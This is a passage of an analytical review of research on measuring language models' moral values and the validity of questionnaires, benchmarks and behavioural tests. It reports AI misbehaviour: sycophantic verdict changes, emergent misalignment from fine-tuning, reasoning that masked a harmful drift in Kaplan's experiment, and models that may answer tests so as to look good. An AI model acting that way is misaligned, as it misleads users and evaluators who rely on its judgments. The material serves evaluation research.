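Disagreement with another model has a larger effect on verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), researchers had pairs of models debate 1,000 everyday conflicts for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed at first in 66.1% of cases and came to agree during the debate in another 24.5%. So 72% of their initial disagreements ended in agreement, with at least one model changing its verdict. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 63%.

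The debates alone don't show instability, because a model that changes its verdict after a good argument is being responsive. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026), which tested models that also process images, comes closer to showing instability. Follow-up messages that contradicted a model's first judgment lowered accuracy for every model on one set of moral questions, but significantly raised it for four models on another. We would expect this if models sometimes give way to contradiction whether or not their first judgment was right.

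How far a model shifts its moral views also depends on how different the other view is. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented models with moral views at varying distances from their own. The models moved towards nearby views, but the shift dropped off sharply beyond a certain distance, which tended to be greater for newer models. Asking each question only once cannot detect this difference between models.

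### After an update

Companies replace models often, so even an accurate profile can go out of date. Costa and colleagues gave two successive DeepSeek models the same items and prompt, so the models' default scores can be compared.

| Foundation | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.57 | 4.50 | −0.07 |
| Fairness | 4.72 | 4.82 | +0.10 |
| Loyalty | 2.95 | 2.92 | −0.03 |
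| Authority | 3.20 | 2.48 | −0.72 |
| Purity | 2.55 | 1.35 | −1.20 |

Only the highest scores in the profile stayed stable. Each score averages 60 ratings. If these varied about as much as the ratings with personas, the standard error from repetition would be about 0.04, so the drops in authority and purity are too large to be chance variation between runs.

Deliberate retraining can change a profile further. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gives MFQ-2 scores for models of three sizes before and after fine-tuning on trivia that left them misaligned. Scores for care, loyalty, authority and proportionality moved in the same direction at all three sizes, but those for equality and purity did not.

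Developers may also update a model without changing its name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. To separate such drift from noise, Kaplan recommends a null test comparing two independent samples from the same version. The difference between these samples should be close to zero, and a change between versions counts as drift only if it is clearly larger than that difference.

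Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The tests covered behaviour such as seeking extra resources or complying with harmful requests, not moral foundations. Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour changed steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before answering, gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters.

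When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, the same retrained model showed a steady shift as well. Its disposition had changed, but reasoning had kept the change out of its answers. If the same thing happens with moral questionnaires, a version that passes a retest with reasoning on could still show a different moral profile to users who switch it off to save time or money.

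## Do the scores predict a model's other judgments and its behaviour?

People who read that a model scores high on fairness usually want to know whether it will treat them fairly. A steady score doesn't show that it will, because a model could rate the fairness items the same way every time and still give unfair advice. Researchers have compared models' moral scores with their answers on other tests and with what they write when someone asks for help. Most found weak links, although their methods account for some of the weakness.

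### General values and particular cases

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) covers general values and the Moral Foundations Vignettes cover particular acts, so scores on the two should agree if both measure the same concerns. Nunes and colleagues gave both tests to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, two models from 2023. Each run put the whole MFQ and all 68 validated vignettes in one conversation, so the model's answers to the first test were in its context during the second. They ran each model 100 times with the MFQ first and 100 times with the vignettes first, and kept 182 runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. They also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2, but could not get enough valid answers from either.

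They first checked whether answers within each test hung together, using Cronbach's alpha. The table gives the average over the foundations.

| Respondent | MFQ | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | .74 | .87 |
| GPT-4 | .81 | .72 |
| Claude 2.1 | .46 | .91 |

When the MFQ came first, Claude's rating of each of the 30 items was the same in every run. Alpha is informative only when ratings vary, so Claude's low MFQ figure does not mean that its answers were erratic.

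The researchers then used the five MFQ scores from each run to predict how wrong the model had rated each kind of violation in the same run. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the vignette ratings that the MFQ scores account for. In the original human study of the vignettes, R² ranged from 0.17 to 0.38, and the matching MFQ score was always a significant predictor. R² ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 for GPT-4 and from 0.04 to 0.10 for Claude. GPT-4's MFQ score was significantly related to its ratings of the matching vignettes only for loyalty. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of every kind of violation, including unfairness and physical harm.

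Even these low values overstate the link, because five predictors unrelated to the outcome would still produce an average R² of 5/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs. That is about 0.03 for both models, and several of the reported values are no higher.

### Is it hypocrisy?

Nunes and colleagues call the two models moral hypocrites, but their statistics don't show hypocrisy. R² measures whether differences on one test correlate with differences on the other. In the human data, these are differences between people, some of whom care more about purity than others. Most differences between runs of one model come from the random draw of tokens, so there is no reason to expect chance variation on the MFQ to match chance variation on the vignettes.

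A model could give the MFQ's fairness items the top rating in every run and always call cheating extremely wrong. Its general values and its verdicts would agree perfectly, but neither would vary, so its MFQ scores couldn't explain any variation. Claude came close to this on the MFQ, where its scores were exactly the same in 99 of 158 runs.

The result does count against the idea that the model takes on a new character, with its own moral outlook, in each run. If that were so, runs with high purity ratings on the MFQ should also have produced strict judgments of purity violations a few messages later.

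A better test of coherence would compare a model's average profile on the two instruments. The profiles do seem broadly similar. The models that Costa and colleagues tested generally scored high on care and fairness on the MFQ, and the six that Oliver and colleagues tested rated violations of those two foundations as the most serious in the vignettes.

The word "hypocrisy" is also problematic. Nunes and colleagues define a hypocritical answer as one in which a value endorsed in general conflicts with a judgment about the same value in a particular case. The philosophers they cite require more, such as deception about what one believes or a lack of moral seriousness. The researchers reply that text is the only evidence available with a language model, so professing a value and then contradicting it is enough. But pretending to hold a value implies having some other view, which their experiment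 did not look for. Both of their tests also consist of ratings on a form, so they don't measure behaviour. Someone who praises fairness but doesn't mind a stranger's cheating is inconsistent, though we would normally call him a hypocrite only if he cheated himself.

### Seventeen models, three tests and three tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared the test scores of 17 models with their behaviour. They treated each model as one respondent, so they studied differences between models rather than between runs. Most were open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and two were versions of Gemini 2.5. Each model took the MFQ and two tests of prejudice five times. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory measures both hostility towards women and "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection.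 The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale covers beliefs such as the idea that Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder.

The researchers began with reliability. They had GPT-5 reword every item, corrected the results by hand, and counted how often a model gave exactly the same rating to both versions. On the MFQ, this ranged from 41% of items for Gemma 3 12B to 85% for Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. They recruited 150 people to answer both versions for comparison and kept 144. All the models passed on the MFQ, because none fell below the usual boundary for outliers in the human data:

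lower boundary = Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Q1 and Q3 are the scores below which a quarter and three quarters of people fall. This standard is lenient because, if people's consistency follows a bell curve, only about one person in 300 is below the boundary. A model could therefore pass while being less consistent than almost everyone.

Models kept far fewer of their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. On the MFQ, they kept between 40% and 72%. On the sexism test, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on the racism test, although it kept all of them when the researchers changed only the punctuation at the end of the prompt. A model that picks options by their position in the list would produce this pattern.

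Next, Jung and colleagues checked whether the tests correlated with one another as they do in people. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures and ranges from −1 to 1. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (0.47), and those with higher authority scores on the MFQ tended to score higher on benevolent sexism (0.43). Models with higher fairness scores tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). All three correlations are in the expected direction, but none reaches the level of about 0.48 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level with 17 models.

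A link between scores on two tests may also show only that models have learned which attitudes go together. Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave 14 models a real person's answers to one psychological scale and asked them to predict that person's answers to six others. The predictions reproduced the correlations between scales found in people, but made them stronger. A model with this knowledge could give matching answers to two tests without behaving in line with either.

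### Advice, reference letters and housing

For each test, Jung and colleagues then chose a task in which a model might show the trait. They excluded Centaur because it did not follow the instructions well enough, leaving 16 models.

For the MFQ, the task was to give advice on 227 dilemmas. Those about care, fairness and loyalty came from DailyDilemmas, a collection by Yu Ying Chiu, Liwei Jiang and Yejin Choi. That collection had too few about authority and purity, so the researchers searched Reddit's advice forums for posts that resembled the MFQ items on those foundations. GPT-4o turned the posts into short dilemmas, and one researcher removed those that did not fit. In one dilemma, an employee wonders whether to tell some colleagues that their boss deliberately left them off the guest list for an event.

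The models answered freely, and GPT-4o judged whether their advice favoured a listed action. Its judgments matched human labels in 88 of 100 sampled cases. A model's score for a foundation is the share of dilemmas in which its advice supported that foundation.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Average share of advice supporting it | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 56% | 44% and 64% |
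| Fairness | 43 | 65% | 59% and 71% |
| Loyalty | 43 | 37% | 32% and 46% |
| Authority | 60 | 28% | 23% and 34% |
| Purity | 44 | 51% | 39% and 57% |

The models' MFQ scores did not predict their advice. For care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, the correlation between a model's score and how strongly its advice reflected that foundation was either negative or weakly positive.

The tests of prejudice were worse predictors. For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations, and the researchers counted words that people stereotypically use about one sex, such as "ambitious" for men and "warm" for women. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who were identical except that one was white and the other Black, and the researchers measured the difference in how prosperous the recommended areas were. On both tasks,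 models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and kindness in its letters for women.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. They also suggest that the rating scale affects the answers, since other researchers have found that models answer differently when they can write freely.

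### How much can sixteen models show?

The researchers conclude that the scores do not reflect how models behave. Their data do not support a link between scores and behaviour, but the evidence that no link exists is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

With sixteen models, even a sample correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. The models also came from only four companies, and models from the same company share much of their training, so the effective sample is smaller still. Larger samples are possible, as in *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), which examined Big Five personality tests on 244 models from 49 families.

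The advice scores also differ too little for a ranking to mean much. On purity, 11 of the 16 models scored between 49% and 52%, a gap of little more than one dilemma out of 44. A rank correlation still depends on the order of these models, which a rerun could easily change.

Noise like this weakens a correlation, as measurement error did between the Norwegian foundation scores. With a reliability of 0.7 for the test and 0.5 for the task, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.35, which a study of 16 models could easily miss. But random noise does not explain a strong negative correlation, so the results on prejudice need another explanation.

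For racism, that explanation may be model size. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to Black and white users rose steadily from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Gemma 3 1B had almost no gap, at 0.01. A small model with no information about Houston's neighbourhoods will pick them more or less at random, so its recommendations to Black and white users will average out the same. A large model has learned where people of each race tend to live. It may also be better at recognising a questionnaire about racism and giving the acceptable answers. Greater capability would then lower the test score and raise the measured bias without the lower score causing the bias, though some users would still get worse recommendations.

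The sexism measure is also flawed, because its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Phrases such as "her work" and "her skills" in a letter about a woman therefore count towards the female total, while "his work" in a letter about a man does not. This inflates every model's score by an amount that depends on how the model writes.

Some of the labels in the advice task are debatable too. In one dilemma, a colleague is underperforming and the user wonders whether to tell the manager. The researchers count reporting him as the loyal choice, presumably because the whole team suffers. In another, they count putting down a dog that has bitten a child as the caring choice. Both labels are defensible, but a model that puts loyalty first might protect the colleague and lose points for it. Advice that favours neither action also earns no points, so a model that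 tends to set out both sides will appear to give no weight to any foundation.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one task for each trait. A general attitude usually predicts average behaviour across many kinds of action better than it predicts any single kind. A person's respect for authority might show in how they talk about the police but not in whether they keep their boss's secrets, and the same could be true of a model.

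### What models would probably reply

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, measured behaviour by how likely a model was to give particular replies to real questions. They used questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory (which include benevolence, tradition, security and power), rather than the MFQ.

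They took 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or the advice column Dear Abby, each with five prepared replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires about their values and personality. If people who valued tradition tended to identify with a reply, it counted as expressing tradition. The researchers then calculated the probability that each of eight open models would produce each reply. For a trait or value c, the score is

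score(c) = (1 / |S_c|) × Σ_s [(1 / |R_c,s|) × Σ_r log P(r | s)]

S_c is the set of questions with at least one reply expressing c, and R_c,s is the set of such replies to question s. The formula averages the log-probabilities of the replies in R_c,s for each question, then averages the results over the questions in S_c. The researchers ranked the values and traits by these scores and compared the ranking with the one from each questionnaire. The table gives the average rank correlation over the eight models.

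| Comparison | Schwartz values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The models differ widely around these averages. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the long values questionnaire and the reply probabilities correlated at 0.72, while for Qwen 3 30B there was almost no correlation (−0.08).

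This design has an advantage over Jung and colleagues' because the researchers checked that the link exists in people. Participants' questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with, including for participants whose data the researchers had not used to label the replies. The questionnaires and the replies are therefore related, but most of that relationship seems to disappear in models.

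Part of the loss may come from the formula. It uses the probability of the whole reply, which falls with every extra token, so a value that appears in long replies gets a low score. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis per token, and the gap remained. But the formula also doesn't compare a reply with the other replies to the same question. Suppose all five replies to one question each have a log-probability of −200, and all five to another each have −100. The model has no preference among the replies to either question, yet a value that appears only in replies to the first will rank far below one that appears only in replies to the second.

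Song and colleagues also tested persona prompts. They told seven of the models to answer as, for example, a man, a person over 80 or someone on the political right, and compared the resulting change in the models' values with the real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale where 1 means the change and the real difference point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the long questionnaire averaged 0.60 and the reply probabilities averaged −0.03. This weakens any inference from the persona studies to behaviour, since a prompt that moves a model's MFQ scores towards those of Norwegians won't necessarily make its advice more like a Norwegian's.

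### What models choose

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote the four options for each question, which are actions that express different Schwartz values. Two experts could identify the option for a given value 91% of the time.

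The models answered these questions and the long Schwartz questionnaire. People did too, but each answered only about a hundred questions. The researchers recruited 55 people and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. The correlation between the values respondents reported and the values their choices expressed was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. With only ten values to correlate, the difference between these figures is not meaningful, and either could be far from the true correlation.

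People show much the same gap between answers and behaviour. In the experiment with the mice, their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who pressed the button. Jung and colleagues, however, contrast models with humans, citing studies in which people's scores on tests of prejudice do relate to their behaviour. Whether a weak link is a special failing of models depends on which human comparison one uses.

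The choices themselves may also be weak evidence of values. In one question, a separated mother is upset that the father is taking their three-year-old son to his new partner's house for a play day without asking her. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, focus on her son's enjoyment, or remind the father of family traditions. Proposing a meeting is sensible advice whatever one's values are. The average profile of the models' choices correlated at 0.99 with the average person's, as we would expect if some values simply tend to produce better suggestions.

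The ten models' choices also correlated almost perfectly, at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. The models agreed less on the questionnaire, where Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70. A questionnaire can't predict differences in the models' choices when there are hardly any.

### Narrower claims and better items

Despite these results, the questionnaires may still be useful, because a score can be valid for a narrower claim without predicting everything a model does.

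The safest inference from a score is that it predicts a model's answers to similar questions in a similar format. Song and colleagues' long and short questionnaires gave similar results for most models. This is useful to someone who wants to know how a model will fill in surveys, perhaps because they are considering using it to test a draft.

Describing the profile that models share is an easier task for the MFQ than telling models apart, which Jung and colleagues tested. In the advice task, the models on average supported fairness and care most often and loyalty and authority least often, which is roughly the order of their usual MFQ scores, except for purity. This agreement is only suggestive, because each foundation had its own dilemmas and some sets may have been easier to support than others. It also may not generalise, since in Huang and colleagues' results even the shared profile on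 the Schwartz values carried over poorly from the questionnaire to the choices.

The donation experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues supports neither claim, because it compared prompts rather than default scores.

Less obvious questionnaire items might bring a model's scores somewhat closer to its replies. Song and colleagues found that models could easily tell what a questionnaire item measured but could hardly ever tell which value or trait a prepared reply expressed. They therefore rewrote all 84 items of their two long questionnaires to make the target less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the share of the variation in item scores explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with 9% expected by chance. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, a change that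 was not clearly significant. The models' answers became less consistent, but on average their profiles agreed better with the reply probabilities on both questionnaires.

This is encouraging for test design, but it is a problem for the many earlier studies that treated consistency between items as evidence of a real trait. When a questionnaire's topic is obvious, some of the consistency evidently comes from the model recognising it. Nobody has yet reported the same experiment with the MFQ, whose items are at least as obvious; one is about whether all children need to learn respect for authority.

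### Getting closer to conduct

Jung and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour directly instead, provided that researchers still use the theory behind the questionnaires to decide which kinds of behaviour to cover.

DailyDilemmas tests models on conflicts that are closer to what users ask about than a runaway trolley is. It contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and the values at stake in both. Researchers count which values a model favours and which it gives up through its choices. Every model faces the same dilemmas, so their results are easy to compare. But the model is still choosing between two listed options with nothing to gain or lose, and the result depends on how well the values fit the actions. Jung and colleagues had to discard some dilemmas as unclear, including one about whether to give flowers to a hospital or an old people's home.

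Free-form advice is more realistic, because people do ask chatbots for it. It also lets a model hedge or suggest something the researchers had not thought of. But someone has to interpret the advice, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's annotators often disagreed about what it meant. GPT-4o's errors in Jung and colleagues' study mostly involved ambiguous answers.

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic used a language model to extract the values that its Claude 3 and 3.5 models had stated or shown in hundreds of thousands of conversations with real users. The researchers sorted more than 3,000 of these values into a taxonomy. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many contexts, while others depended on the topic. "Healthy boundaries", which a questionnaire with a fixed list of foundations would not have found, came up in relationship advice.

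This approach gives the most realistic picture, since nobody was testing the model and the requests were real, but researchers have almost no control over the conditions. If one company's model expresses more concern for harm than another's, that may be because its users ask about more dangerous things. The conversations are private, so outside researchers can't check them. Models also don't always act on the values they express. For example, a model can praise transparency in a reply that leaves out an inconvenient fact.

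All these methods study text, but models increasingly act as agents, using software to carry out tasks, and their actions may differ from their words. Huang and colleagues cite work by Li, Shirado and Das in which models avoided overt bias in written answers but still showed bias in their decisions as agents.

Researchers could recover some of the lost control by collecting real requests once, with the users' permission, and sending the same ones to every model. This would allow a fair comparison on realistic questions, but only for the opening message of each conversation, because a user's second message depends on what the original model replied.

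## Is the model judging the case or reproducing a familiar answer?

Psychologists could usually assume that most people they gave the switch and footbridge cases had not read the research, but a language model's training text probably includes the classic essays, the questionnaires and decades of commentary on both. If a model approves of pulling the switch but not of pushing the man off the footbridge, those verdicts alone can't show whether it weighed the two cases or reproduced the field's best-known finding.

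### Where a familiar answer comes from

A model may repeat a verdict it memorised along with the item or a discussion of it. It may give the kind of answer its developers rewarded on recognisable moral topics during training. Or it may recognise that it is taking a test and give answers that look good. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the question.

| Source of the answer | New case with the same moral conflict | Same topic, hidden in an ordinary request | Same wording, without signs of a test |
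|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised item or verdict | May change | May change | Stays the same |
| Trained-in response to a topic | Stays the same | May change | Stays the same |
| Answering for the test | Stays the same if it still looks like a test | May change | May change |

A simple prompt can show that a model's training covered a test item. "You know the Trolley Problem" doesn't describe the case, so a model can answer only from what it learned in training. This doesn't show that the model is copying a verdict, and the trolley literature contains verdicts on both sides.

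Some indirect evidence suggests that models rely on familiar phrasing. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues of models that scored higher than people on ethics datasets. Simple rewording of the items could reverse the models' verdicts even when the moral content stayed the same. Memorised phrasing would explain this, but so would a general sensitivity to format, which affects models on unfamiliar items too. A direct test would check whether a model can complete an item word for word from its first half, or whether it answers differently on items published before and after its training text was collected.

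There is better evidence for trained-in responses. Oh and Demberg describe how training on human preferences can favour answers that evaluators like over answers that are true. In Jung and colleagues' study, models with lower scores on questionnaires about sexism and racism tended to show more bias in reference letters and housing advice, although model size and a faulty word list may explain part of this. Song and colleagues found that models' questionnaire profiles matched their likely replies to real questions more closely when the topic of the questionnaire items was no longer obvious.

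The evidence for test recognition is the weakest. Song and colleagues showed that models can easily tell what a questionnaire item measures, but this explains their answers only if it also changes them. The rewritten items can't show whether it does, because hiding the topic would weaken a trained-in response just as much. Researchers would have to change only the question's apparent purpose, for example by presenting it once as part of a psychological questionnaire and once as a message from a worried user.

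### Performance and competence

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, argues that current tests measure the wrong thing. They check whether a model gives morally appropriate answers (moral performance), but not whether it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations (moral competence). The researchers want evidence of competence because they think it is the best sign that a model will go on performing well at scale. This account of their argument comes from UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy.

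We often infer people's competence from their performance, but Haas and colleagues give three reasons why this inference is harder with models. They call one of them the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The proposed remedy is to write new questions designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a situation the training data is unlikely to contain many opinions about. Researchers should also repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats, because models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended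 form.

The second difficulty is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations interact and their importance depends on context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore propose scenarios with replaceable details, some morally relevant and others not. A competent model's answer should change with the relevant details and not with the others.

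The third difficulty they identify is pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so no question, however well designed, has one correct answer for every setting. The researchers suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

People also learn their moral views from others, and we don't usually call a well-brought-up person a facsimile. So learning from text can't by itself disqualify a model's answers. The test is whether the answers respond to the relevant facts in cases the text didn't cover, and changing a case's replaceable details is a good way to find out. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

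### When the relevant facts are harder to find

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can find the morally relevant facts for themselves. They argue that the writer of a typical vignette has already done much of this for the model by leaving out morally irrelevant details, using words such as "steal" or "save" that signal what is at stake, and ending with a request for a judgment.

In the first experiment, six models answered 12 vignettes from published datasets. For each vignette, the models listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explain​ed why each mattered, reached an overall judgment and named further information that would help. Members of the public did the same. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

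The researchers analysed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent i a skill score β_i. The probability that raters prefer i's response to j's is

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j)))

On a scale where the public's score is zero, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means raters would prefer its response to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks.

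The second experiment started from an unpublished collection of stories. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and bury the relevant features among irrelevant details. A moral philosopher then chose 12 of the rewritten stories. The table converts the reported scores for identifying relevant features into the percentage of comparisons the model would win against the public.

| Model | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
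|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The models mainly had difficulty identifying which features mattered, though Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighing them. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than the public at noticing missing information.

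The reversal can't show how much the models had relied on memory. The new scenarios were unpublished, but they also had more neutral language and more irrelevant detail, and the raters were mostly British instead of North American. Any of these could have contributed. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had rewritten the scenarios itself.

The human standard is uncertain too. For every vignette, the researchers picked the best of several human responses but used each model's first response, which put the models at a disadvantage in both experiments. In the second experiment, raters judged responses from professional philosophers no better than those from the public. Perhaps these cases needed no special training, or perhaps the raters didn't recognise it. An average of 73% of raters agreed with the majority on each comparison, but with only eight or nine raters, random choices would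 produce about 64% agreement.

### Scoring the reasoning

A model can also reach an acceptable verdict by bad reasoning. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores the reasoning instead of the verdict. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), professional philosophers wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria for a good analysis of each one. Another language model checks whether a response meets each criterion. Frontier models typically score between 60% and 75%, which suggests they leave out a good deal of what the philosophers wanted.

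Zhu and Lazar dispute this pessimistic reading. (Lazar also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*.) They point out that the philosophers listed everything a good analysis might contain, while the models wrote an ordinary response and had to choose what to include. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics too, those rubrics covered most of the philosophers' points. The table gives weighted percentages for 100 dilemmas.

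| Model | Philosophers' criteria covered by the model's rubric | Criteria met by its ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar also criticized the rubrics. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe something most good responses would include, but GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the human-written criteria as too specific. Some combined several requirements. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

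Some of the original criteria were probably too demanding, but easier criteria raise scores whether or not the old ones were unfair. The two models that revised the criteria were also among the 13 that Zhu and Lazar scored. After the revision, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2%. Either small models reason about morality as well as much larger ones, or the revised test mainly rewards mentioning standard considerations.

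The same doubt applies to the rubrics that models wrote. Llama 3.2 3B's rubrics covered 81% of the philosophers' points. But a list of general considerations, such as who would be affected and what they had agreed to, could match many of those points, and a model could learn such a list from ethics textbooks. The result is good evidence that models know what philosophers look for, but it doesn't solve the facsimile problem.

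Zhu and Lazar count Kilov and colleagues among the researchers whose sceptical claims go too far, but they did not reanalyse the data from *Discerning What Matters*. They also concede that a model that writes a good rubric may still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters. Kilov and colleagues' second experiment came closer to those settings.

Kilov and colleagues disagree with Zhu and Lazar mainly about what it means when a model leaves out a consideration. Kilov and colleagues treat noticing relevant considerations as part of moral competence. Zhu and Lazar reply that an omission may only show that the prompt did not bring out what the model knows. They add that nobody has measured how well human analyses would score on MoReBench, so a score of 70% can't be called low by human standards. These points are a fair correction to claims about what models can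 do, but a consideration that a model could have listed and didn't still doesn't help a person asking for advice.

### Generating new dilemmas

Models may already know the published items, so one remedy is to produce new ones. Fränken and colleagues did this with OffTheRails, a benchmark of 50 scenarios in eight versions each. They started from a causal diagram rather than a story. The diagram varies whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or would happen anyway, and whether the person acts or fails to prevent it.

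GPT-4 then filled in the details, such as the architect and her park, and the researchers used a program to assemble these parts into items. They had to generate the means and side-effect versions separately because GPT-4 confused the two when it wrote both at once.

This design lets researchers change one morally relevant fact while keeping the rest of the story. In ten of the scenarios, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, like people, judged acts less permissible when the harm was a means to an end or could have been avoided. The models' permissibility judgments correlated with people's, but their judgments of whether the person acting had intended the harm matched less well, partly because the models often gave a neutral answer.

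The stories are new, but they all vary the same three factors, which philosophers and psychologists have discussed for decades. The example items also state that the character "faces a moral dilemma" and specify the harm, so the tested model doesn't have to recognize either. A language model fills in the details of the stories, so these details may also resemble text common in other models' training data.

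Generated items also become public. Kilov and colleagues took three of their first 12 vignettes from OffTheRails, and they list possible contamination as a limitation of that experiment. Researchers can keep generating new items, which is an advantage over a fixed questionnaire. But comparing models tested on different sets requires evidence that the sets are equally difficult.

MoReBench changes what researchers score but still uses fixed cases. Half of its dilemmas are public, each dilemma gives the facts in one prepared description, and the criteria stay the same whatever approach the model takes. Developers could train a model to mention the expected considerations without improving its advice in other cases.

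### Looking for a coherent policy

Some researchers test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, which doesn't require a correct answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) puts nine frontier models in charge of simulated tasks. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been instructed to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests it must act at once to prevent a harmful spill.

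Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario with the same moral content, then raised the stakes in five steps. For the leak, the stakes ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. A model could pass by always intervening, always waiting, or switching when the danger became great enough. It failed if its choices went back and forth as the danger grew, or if they depended on the wording. The researchers also tested whether a model would choose an option that everyone involved considered worse.

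No model was coherent in all three scenarios, and coherence in one did not predict coherence in another. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a settled policy. The scenarios were new, so memorised verdicts can't explain these choices, but the models' behaviour didn't show consistent judgment either.

### Do the answers imply a ranking of values?

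If a model weighs its values against each other, those values should have some order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by checking whether a model's preferences are transitive, meaning that whenever x is worse than y and y is worse than z, x is also worse than z.

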